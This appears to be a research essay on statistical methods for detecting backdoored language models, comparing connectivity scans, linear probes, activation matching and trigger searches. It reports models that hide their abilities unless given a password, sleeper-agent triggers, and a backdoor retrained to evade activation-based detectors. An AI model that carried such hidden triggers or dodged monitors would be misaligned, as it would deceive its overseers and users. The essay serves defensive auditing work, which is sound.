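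Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) points out that the tests don't have to be independent either. Using the same shuffle for every head preserves the correlations between heads, and correlated tests give fewer separate chances for a false alarm. If the pairs came in sets of ten near-copies, the threshold for t would fall from about 5.3 to 4.9.

Evidence from brain recordings supports this approach. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* repeatedly divided normal mice into two random groups and compared their connectivity maps, so any difference it detected was a false alarm. A common method that relies on distributional assumptions raised a false alarm in 62% of comparisons, while permutation kept the rate to the intended 5%.

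### What to shuffle

Shuffling the trigger and control labels directly is wrong for PPI, because it also removes the trigger's effect on average activity. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, recommend the Freedman-Lane procedure for such cases. Applied to one pair of heads, it has four steps:

1. Fit the full regression to the real data and calculate the t-value for the interaction.
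2. Fit the regression again without the interaction, which gives a predicted activity for head C on each prompt and an error.
3. Shuffle the errors and add them back to the predictions. The new data keep the ordinary slope and the effect of the trigger on average activity, but contain no interaction.
4. Fit the full regression to the new data and calculate the t-value again.

The investigator repeats the last two steps for every shuffle.

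Shuffling assumes the errors have the same distribution in every condition. A trigger may break this assumption by making head C more variable. Winkler and colleagues describe an alternative that allows unequal variances. It reverses the signs of randomly chosen errors instead of shuffling them, and it requires the errors to be symmetric around zero.

### A dead salmon in a language model

A corrected test can still find structure in a model that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after the 2009 scan of a dead fish, demonstrates this with a copy of BERT, an early language model, that had random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether activity in each layer correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Some of the correlations had p < 0.05.

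The researchers deliberately left out any correction for multiple tests, and they expect that one would remove these correlations. Their more troubling result is that a probe trained on the random model's activity predicted the reviewer's opinion better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help here, because even a random network's activity carries some real information about which words it received.

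The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a trained model and on random copies of it. The p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of copies and b is the number that score at least as well as the trained model. In a test with 20 copies and 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat chance, but none significantly beat the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only those on the middle layers significantly beat the copies.

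The result for film reviews is weaker than it sounds, because the lowest possible p-value with 20 copies is 0.048, so a layer had to beat all 20 to be significant. The trained model's advantage also grew in the later layers, so more copies might have shown that these layers contain something learned.

### When several circuits fit

The same paper argues that, at a deeper level, false discoveries occur because several incompatible explanations can fit a model equally well. In its simplest example, components A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If the researchers remove either component, the other still produces every correct output. A test that removes components therefore accepts A alone, B alone or both together as the circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice, because A alone and B alone are equally small.

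A different intervention shows that A and B are both part of the circuit. If the input is 0 and the researchers set A to 1, the output becomes 1. The same happens if they set B to 1 instead.

PPI could not separate A from B, because their activity is identical on every prompt. The regression would give both the same slope, and more prompts wouldn't help. A real backdoor is likely to contain near-copies like these. In Gaperon-8B, for instance, many heads carry the trigger's signal to the last token at the same time.

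### Does the same circuit appear twice?

If several circuits fit, small changes in the method may decide which one a researcher finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how often this happens with attribution patching and its variants in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple tasks, such as choosing a verb form that agrees with its noun, and used the Jaccard index to measure how much the circuits' connections overlapped.

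Circuits found in 100 random samples of the same prompts, drawn with repeats allowed, had an average pairwise Jaccard index of 0.56. Circuits from paraphrased prompts were more alike, at 0.80.

The choice of settings mattered much more. On a task about comparing years, two settings for Llama gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, a Jaccard index of 0.09. Each circuit differed from the full model's answer on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly better. We would expect this if several circuits fit the model's behavior.

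On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, two settings produced circuits of six and nine connections, with one connection in common. But the Llama circuits for this task disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Because they matched the model so poorly, their instability is weaker evidence about circuits that work.

Exact methods also give unstable results. When the researchers measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of that effect across prompts was often about half its average. With attribution patching, which approximates the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

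Méloux and colleagues suggest, as a tentative minimum, calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index across at least 100 random samples is above 0.8. A connectivity scan should meet the same standard. However, if the trigger changes many connections and the scan detects only some of them, it could report different connections each time and still be right about all of them. For example, if the trigger changes 50 connections and each scan detects a random 80% of them, two scans would share about 32 and have a Jaccard index of about 0.67. The researcher should therefore check the individual connections as well as the overlap between scans.

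### Are random weights too weak a comparison?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating a random network is a weak test. A trained model differs from a random one in everything it has learned, including grammar and facts, so a scan that finds more changed connections in the trained model may only be detecting that it has learned what the trigger's words mean.

Comparisons that change less of the model are more informative. In one experiment, the same paper tested whether Pythia-160M represents where places are on a map. The random copies had the trained model's initial token representations, and only their later layers were randomised. These representations already contained some geographical information, so the comparison measured what the later layers added. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) leaves the model unchanged and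 compares the components it selected with random ones, matched in number and in distribution across layers.

For a backdoor, the best comparison is a copy of the model without the backdoor, trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with ordinary answers. Both models have then had the same exposure to the trigger, but only one has learned to misbehave when it appears.

An investigator needs more than one clean copy, because two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compared changes caused by later training with this run-to-run noise. Fine-tuning on example answers changed the models' activity by about 16 standard deviations more than the noise, but the effect of reinforcement learning was indistinguishable from the noise. By the permutation formula, reaching p = 0.05 for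 a single backdoored model takes at least 19 clean copies.

Even a method that passes every comparison of this kind can be wrong about what it finds. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a common way of labelling the features that sparse autoencoders find. If a feature is much more active than usual before a certain word, researchers assume that it helps to predict that word. The method correctly rejected all 16 artificial features built to fool it. But among the real features that passed, removing the feature hurt predictions of the associated word more than other predictions in only 45% of cases.

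The method did help, since the figure for comparable unselected features was 0.5%. Some of the other 55% may have had effects too small to detect. Still, a connectivity scan could easily have a similar record. The pairs it reported would be far more likely than other pairs to have really changed, but interventions would fail to confirm many of them.

### False alarms caused by the trigger

Adding a trigger makes the prompt longer, which can change a connection in any model. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens. A nine-token trigger reduces each token's share from 1% to 0.92%, so the influence of an earlier head's output at any of the original tokens falls by 8%. A control phrase of the same length in the same place causes the same drop, so comparing the trigger prompt with the control prompt removes the effect of length.

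Rare text also changes activity whether or not it is a trigger. An equally rare control phrase corrects for some of this, but no phrase matches the trigger in every respect, so several control phrases are better than one. The clean copies show how a model without the backdoor responds to the trigger itself. Suppose the slope between two heads in the backdoored model is 0.9 with the trigger and 0.5 with the control phrase, and in the clean copies it is 0.6 and 0.5. The trigger raises the slope by 0.4 in the backdoored model and by 0.1 in the clean copies, so the backdoor accounts for the other 0.3.

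Tokens from the same prompt resemble one another, so treating each one as a separate observation overstates the amount of data. If each prompt supplies 20 tokens, and both the seed and the error have a correlation of 0.5 between tokens of the same prompt, the true standard error is 2.4 times the regression's estimate. At p < 0.05, about 41% of unchanged connections would then appear to change, producing about 210,000 false alarms instead of 25,400.

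The investigator can avoid this by taking one number per head from each prompt, or by keeping all the tokens of a prompt together in one block when shuffling. The plain, control and trigger versions of a question should also stay in the same block. *Multi-level block permutation* found that shuffling in blocks keeps false positives under control even when observations are strongly related, though the test loses some power. Because repeating prompts doesn't create more data, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) counts only distinct pairs of prompts and doesn't run its permutation test with fewer than eight.

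The change in the model's answer is the most difficult problem. Suppose the backdoor works on half of the triggered prompts, and when it does, activity in heads A and C rises by 2 because both respond to the coming change of language. If each head also varies independently with a variance of 1, the slope between them is 0.5 on triggered prompts and zero on prompts without the trigger. PPI would report a changed connection even though neither head affects the other.

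Measuring activity before the answer begins does not prevent this, because the model has already started to prepare its answer. Including ordinary prompts that lead to the same kind of answer, such as French text, helps identify heads that merely track the output. Adding a column for whether the backdoor worked is risky because, if both heads affect the output, comparing only prompts with the same output can create a correlation between them. The reliable check is to push A with and without the trigger and measure whether C responds differently.

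Finally, selecting the largest of half a million measured changes exaggerates its size. Suppose no connection changed, and each difference in slope has a standard error of 0.07, as in the design with 400 questions. If the tests were independent, the largest apparent change would still be about 0.34. On new questions, the same connection would show a change of about zero. The investigator should therefore select connections on one set of questions and measure them on another.

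### A fair test

Nobody appears to have tested a connectivity scan on models whose changed connections are already known. The planted models that Masiak and colleagues built would allow this test if the poisoned examples train only the adapter units that act on queries and keys. This restriction forces the trigger to change connections.

A reasonable test would use 20 such models, each with a different trigger and planted location, and 20 clean copies trained on the same prompts with ordinary answers. It should also include some backdoors that work only by switching on a new component. PPI should miss these, while a comparison of average activity should find them. Without them, the test might not distinguish a method that detects changes in connections from one that reacts to any effect of a trigger.

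Before starting, the researchers should choose the token and direction along which they measure each head, the control phrases and the smallest change that matters. They can then push every head with and without the trigger on a few dozen prompts to see which connections really changed. The people who run the scan should not see these results or know which models are clean.

The scan also needs a check in which any difference it reports is a false alarm. For each clean copy, the researchers can split the questions at random into two groups, use the same control phrase in both, and scan for differences between the groups. About one scan in 20 should report a difference. If four or more in 20 do, the error rate is probably too high, because a correct method would give that result less than 2% of the time.

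| Measurement | Result in favour of the scan | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of control prompts | About one scan in 20 reports a change | Four or more scans report changes |
| Trigger compared with control phrases | More changes in backdoored models than in clean copies | About as many in both |
| New questions | Most reported changes recur | Most shrink to almost nothing |
| Pushes with and without the trigger | Confirm most reports, and few unreported pairs from the same layers | Confirm both about equally often |
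| Planted locations | The scan finds them more often than a comparison of average activity does | Average activity finds them just as well |
| Computing time | The scan finds most changed connections for much less than the cost of pushing every head | Pushing every head costs little more |

The conditions in the last two rows are the hardest to meet. A scan could have a perfect false-positive rate and still be unnecessary if comparing average activity locates the backdoor, or if it is feasible to measure every connection directly. Failure on models with planted backdoors would be strong evidence against the method, because the trigger is known and the backdoor has to change connections. Success would be weaker evidence for it, since a backdoor confined to a few adapter units may be much easier to find than one that training has spread across the whole model.

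## Can a connectivity scan find a backdoor whose trigger is unknown?

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't label the prompts for a PPI regression. Dropping the labels doesn't solve the problem, because recordings cover only the prompts in the sample. If a trigger occurs once in a million prompts, the chance that 100,000 prompts include it at least once is

1 − 0.999999^100,000 = 9.5%

If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a sample needs about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one that does. That sample would contain only about three triggered prompts on average, which is too few to estimate a slope, and they would be unlabeled. An arbitrary string of nine tokens may never occur in ordinary text.

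A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. If 100,000 random prompts never set off a backdoor, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the trigger occurs in fewer than about one in 33,000 such prompts.

An auditor can't find a circuit that stays completely inactive on the sampled prompts, whatever statistic they calculate from the recordings. But they can monitor the model in use, where the trigger does appear. A backdoor may also leave traces in the model's activity on ordinary prompts or on prompts that resemble the trigger.

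Inspecting the weights requires no prompts. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, also called trojans. In that programme, weight analysis worked best on small models with a reference set for comparison, and much less well on large ones. Capacity between attention heads is also calculated from weights, so a scan based on it would probably have the same weakness.

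### Clustering live traffic

A monitor could calculate the correlations between heads within each prompt and cluster the prompts into "states", as brain researchers do with sliding windows. Ideally, one state would appear only when the trigger is present.

Triggered prompts are too rare for k-means clustering to isolate. K-means groups prompts to minimise the total squared distance between each prompt and its group's average. Suppose a million ordinary prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on some measure. Splitting them into two groups at the average reduces the total by about 640,000. Giving one triggered prompt its own group reduces the total by roughly the square of its distance from the average, so k-means would isolate that prompt only if it lay more than about 800 standard deviations away.

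A method that looks for isolated points could find a single triggered prompt, but it would also find other unusual prompts. Mohapatra and Bassett showed that ordinary instructions change the influence between heads, so a rare, harmless task could look as unusual as a trigger. If one ordinary prompt in a thousand looks that unusual, the method would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real trigger.

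Prompts are also short. With only one number per head, a single prompt doesn't provide enough data to compute a correlation, so the monitor has to treat tokens as observations. Suppose a prompt's 100 tokens are worth 20 independent observations, because nearby tokens resemble one another. The standard error of z is then 0.24. Limiting false alarms to one in a million prompts requires an alarm threshold 4.75 standard errors above the normal value. For a single pair of heads with a normal correlation of 0.2, the correlation would have to rise to nearly 0.9 to have a 50% chance of detection. Combining many pairs would reduce the error, but choosing the right pairs requires triggered examples.

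Local influence avoids this sampling error because the monitor can calculate it exactly for one prompt. But calculating it for every head takes too much computation, so it is practical only for a few connections or for prompts that already look suspicious.

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, tested a method close to state clustering. They fine-tuned two models to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and tested six models on prompts with hidden instructions in retrieved text. They treated the activity on each prompt as a point and used persistent homology, which links points at increasing distances and records when clusters merge and when loops form and fill in. Under both kinds of attack, the points formed fewer, larger structures. In the hidden-instruction tests, a classifier trained on these measurements was always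 right.

However, each item it classified was a labelled batch of 4,096 prompts, all of the same kind. At one trigger per million prompts, only 0.4% of batches of that size in live traffic would contain a triggered prompt. A standard linear classifier, classifying one prompt at a time, was also right at least 99.5% of the time in the five layers of Mistral 7B where the researchers compared the two.

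### Probes and rare triggers

A connectivity monitor therefore has to compete with linear probes. In April 2024, Anthropic built a linear probe for the original sleeper agents from two short texts. Both ask the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the model answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Subtracting the activity for one answer from the activity for the other gives a direction in the residual stream. The probe scores a new prompt by the model's activity along that direction, measured before the answer begins.

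The probe needs no clean reference model and no example of the trigger or of insecure code. Its AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, was 99.3%. As expected, the same method did not separate the two kinds of prompt in a model without the backdoor.

Even at 99.3%, a rare trigger can still be hard to find, because on average 0.7% of ordinary prompts score higher than a triggered one. That would be 7,000 prompts in every million if live traffic resembled the test prompts.

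The backdoor may also have been unusually easy to detect. Most random directions made poor probes, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The trigger was the largest source of variation in the middle layers across a set of coding questions with and without it. Anthropic warned that this could be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* later suggested that the test models may have been too simple.

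The share of prompts that contain the trigger also matters. Suppose a trigger shifts activity by 10 standard deviations along some direction. If half the prompts contain it, the shift adds 25 to an ordinary variance of 1 along that direction. If only one prompt in a million contains it, the shift adds 0.0001, so the largest source of variation would be something else.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared detectors on a simple trigger and two harder cases, a trigger that depends on context and a model built to hide its trigger from detectors that read activity. All the detectors exceeded an AUROC of 0.94 on the simple trigger once the model had learned it well. At an AUROC of 0.94, an average of 60,000 in every million ordinary prompts would still rank as more suspicious than a triggered one. The paper's own method, which doesn't rely on patterns of activity,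 detected the hidden trigger perfectly.

Another approach is to subtract the activity of a clean model. Kumar did this in May 2026 for the small model whose trigger is the year 2024, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The best feature was active on 25% of triggered prompts and no untriggered ones.

Kumar points out that these exact figures follow mechanically from the design. A feature counted as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test prompts, and 500 of the test prompts contained the trigger. If all 125 contain the trigger, the feature detects 25% of the triggered prompts with no false alarms. If only one prompt in a million contained the trigger, the same rule would flag 50,000 prompts per million, and about one of those would contain the trigger.

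Subtracting the clean base model's activity helped, whereas an autoencoder trained on the activity of both models side by side found almost no feature that isolated the trigger. But an auditor would need that base model, and Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features using trigger labels, which an auditor wouldn't have if the trigger were unknown.

### Trojan detection from neuron correlations

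The closest precedent for a connectivity scan is *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021), in which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues trained 70 backdoored and 70 clean networks to recognise images of handwritten digits. They correlated the activity of every pair of neurons across many images, defined the distance between two neurons as 1 minus their correlation, and applied persistent homology to those distances.

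Neurons were more strongly correlated on average in the backdoored networks than in clean ones. The longest-lasting loop often included a strong correlation between an early layer and a late one, which the researchers interpret as a shortcut from the trigger to the output. The two layers could also be active at the same time without a shortcut between them.

Those measurements used images that contained the trigger. For the detector, the researchers assumed that the auditor has only a few clean images, and they made many variants of each by changing one pixel or small patch at a time. They then trained a classifier on 12 topological measures of networks labelled as clean or backdoored.

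| Networks tested | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, handwritten digits | 85% | 0.89 |
| ResNet18, handwritten digits | 87% | 0.97 |
| ResNet18, small photographs | 93% | 0.97 |
| DenseNet121, small photographs | 84% | 0.93 |
| ResNet, competition data | 77% | 0.87 |
| DenseNet, competition data | 62% | 0.69 |

Using topology clearly helped on the LeNet5 networks, where a classifier that used the correlations directly was right only 59% of the time. But the topological method did much worse on the competition data, which other people had prepared for the TrojAI programme.

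The researchers don't report a separate false-alarm rate. If the detector's 85% accuracy applies equally to clean and backdoored networks, and 10 of 1,000 networks have a backdoor, it would flag eight or nine of the backdoored networks and about 150 clean ones.

The method seems to have stayed limited to image networks. Reese and colleagues found that detectors built for images often fail on language, and that adapting them took significant work. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a counterpart for language that uses attention patterns instead of correlations. In backdoored versions of BERT, certain attention heads consistently focus on the trigger's tokens and override the context.

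Changing one pixel at a time also has no low-compute equivalent in text. Replacing each token of a 100-token prompt with every entry in a 100,000-token vocabulary takes 10 million runs. Still, the image result shows that a correlation scan can sometimes detect a backdoor without the trigger, if the altered inputs partly activate the circuit and the auditor has many labelled models to learn from.

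### Prompts near the trigger

Many language-model backdoors activate on inputs other than the exact trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger, such as the first few letters of DEPLOYMENT, can activate the backdoor, and that a single token is enough in some models. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words that differed from the planted trigger also produced the malicious behaviour.

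This makes sampling much easier. If 100 variants each occur once in a million prompts, a sample of 100,000 prompts will contain about ten on average, and almost certainly at least one.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, from September 2026, uses a subtler trace. The auditor takes a public model assumed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's residual stream on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the fine-tuned model learns the suspect's normal activity but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activity still differs.

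The test used 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Two groups matched only part of this trigger condition. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above average, and the group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.74 above.

If scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 518 group scores would be about 3 by chance. The Harry Potter group is therefore a strong lead, but the other group's score would stand out only to someone who already knew which group to look for.

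Across eight backdoored models, the method scored 0.40 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first. Random order scored 0.16 to 0.31. The researchers placed a few of the groups near triggers by hand, which helped. They report no false-alarm rate for clean models, where the method would still rank some group first.

The method struggles with triggers that are arbitrary strings, because no other text is close to them in meaning. For two models with such triggers, the highest-ranked groups included requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks. This suggests that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals, but it doesn't reveal the string. Independently trained models also differ in what they refuse, so part of the signal may not come from tampering.

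An attacker can weaken the signal, but the backdoor then works less often. The researchers retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for differing from the clean model on ordinary and near-trigger prompts. At the lowest penalty, the relevant group fell from 1st place to 31st, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48%. They conclude that evading detection means sacrificing the backdoor, but a 48% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try several times.

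Microsoft's scanner avoids the sampling problem differently, by having the suspect model produce candidate triggers. When prompted with only the special markers of its chat format, a backdoored model often repeats fragments of its poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner then scores short pieces of this text for two signs of a real trigger. The model's attention to a real trigger is almost independent of the rest of the prompt, and the trigger makes the output much more predictable.

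This scanner needs neither a clean model nor knowledge of the bad behaviour. It works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response, and less well for open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. It also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data. The activation-matching researchers found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they trained themselves.

### When the bad behaviour is known

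For a 2026 benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assume that the auditor knows what the attacker wants, such as making the model comply with harmful requests, but not the trigger. They argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's goal, partly because models also respond to countless harmless triggers. For example, the words "Respond Spanish" switch a model's language much as a backdoor trigger would.

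The activation-matching results show that "nobody can" is too strong. But the argument about harmless equivalents also applies to connectivity, because an instruction to answer in Spanish probably changes many connections, and we couldn't tell from those changes alone that they are harmless.

An auditor who knows the behaviour can try tokens one at a time and check whether each one produces it. The researchers tried 12,000 random tokens along with a list of likely triggers. In most models the planted trigger was among the most effective tokens, but many others also made the models comply. In Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked near the middle.

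Two gradient-based searches found effective jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A third method recovered the trigger 42% of the time. It uses second derivatives to measure how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal.

This is close to what PPI measures, since b3 is also a second-order effect. The benchmark therefore somewhat supports looking for changed connections, at least when the auditor knows the behaviour and can supply candidate triggers.

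### What connectivity would have to add

Existing methods set the standard for a connectivity scan, although their results are not directly comparable.

| Method | What it needs | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (Anthropic) | The trigger arriving in live traffic | AUROC of 99.3% | An average of 0.7% of ordinary prompts outscore a triggered one |
| Activation differences (Kumar) | The base model and trigger labels | 25% of triggered prompts | None in 2,000 prompts, by a rule that favours this result |
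| Activation matching | A clean model and prompts near the trigger | Ranks relevant prompts above chance in all eight backdoored models | No rate given |
| Scanner (Microsoft) | Memorised poisoned data | Called effective, no rate given | Called low, no rate given |
| Second derivatives (Hughes and colleagues) | The bad behaviour and candidate tokens | 42% of triggers | No rate given |

To be useful for live monitoring, a connectivity measure would have to catch triggered prompts that a probe misses, without raising more false alarms. A probe needs almost no extra computation because it uses activity the model has already computed. A probe in the right place may also detect a changed connection indirectly, by picking up the activity that caused the change. Connectivity is most likely to help against backdoors trained to keep activity looking normal in the places where probes read it.

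In an audit before release, an investigator could use the model instead of the trigger as the condition. In a PPI regression on ordinary prompts, p would be 1 for the suspect model and 0 for a clean model fine-tuned from the same base. The coefficient b3 would then show which connections differ between the models, without requiring the trigger. This comparison would need several clean models. The extra work is worthwhile only if comparing connections leads to the trigger more often than comparing activity does.

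An investigator could use the benchmark for a more direct test by measuring how each candidate token changes the influence between the heads involved in refusal, then checking whether these changes identify the planted trigger more than 42% of the time. The test should include clean models, because some token will rank first even in a model with no backdoor.

Interventions can also reach states that no sampled prompt produces, as with the feature that switched Gaperon-8B to French without the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could push activity in many directions and watch for harmful output. Random pushes are inefficient, because in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any particular direction. The push would have to be about 64 times as strong as one in the right direction, which would probably disrupt the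 model in other ways. The auditor could instead try the shorter list of directions in which attention heads write, but would still have to recognise the harmful output.
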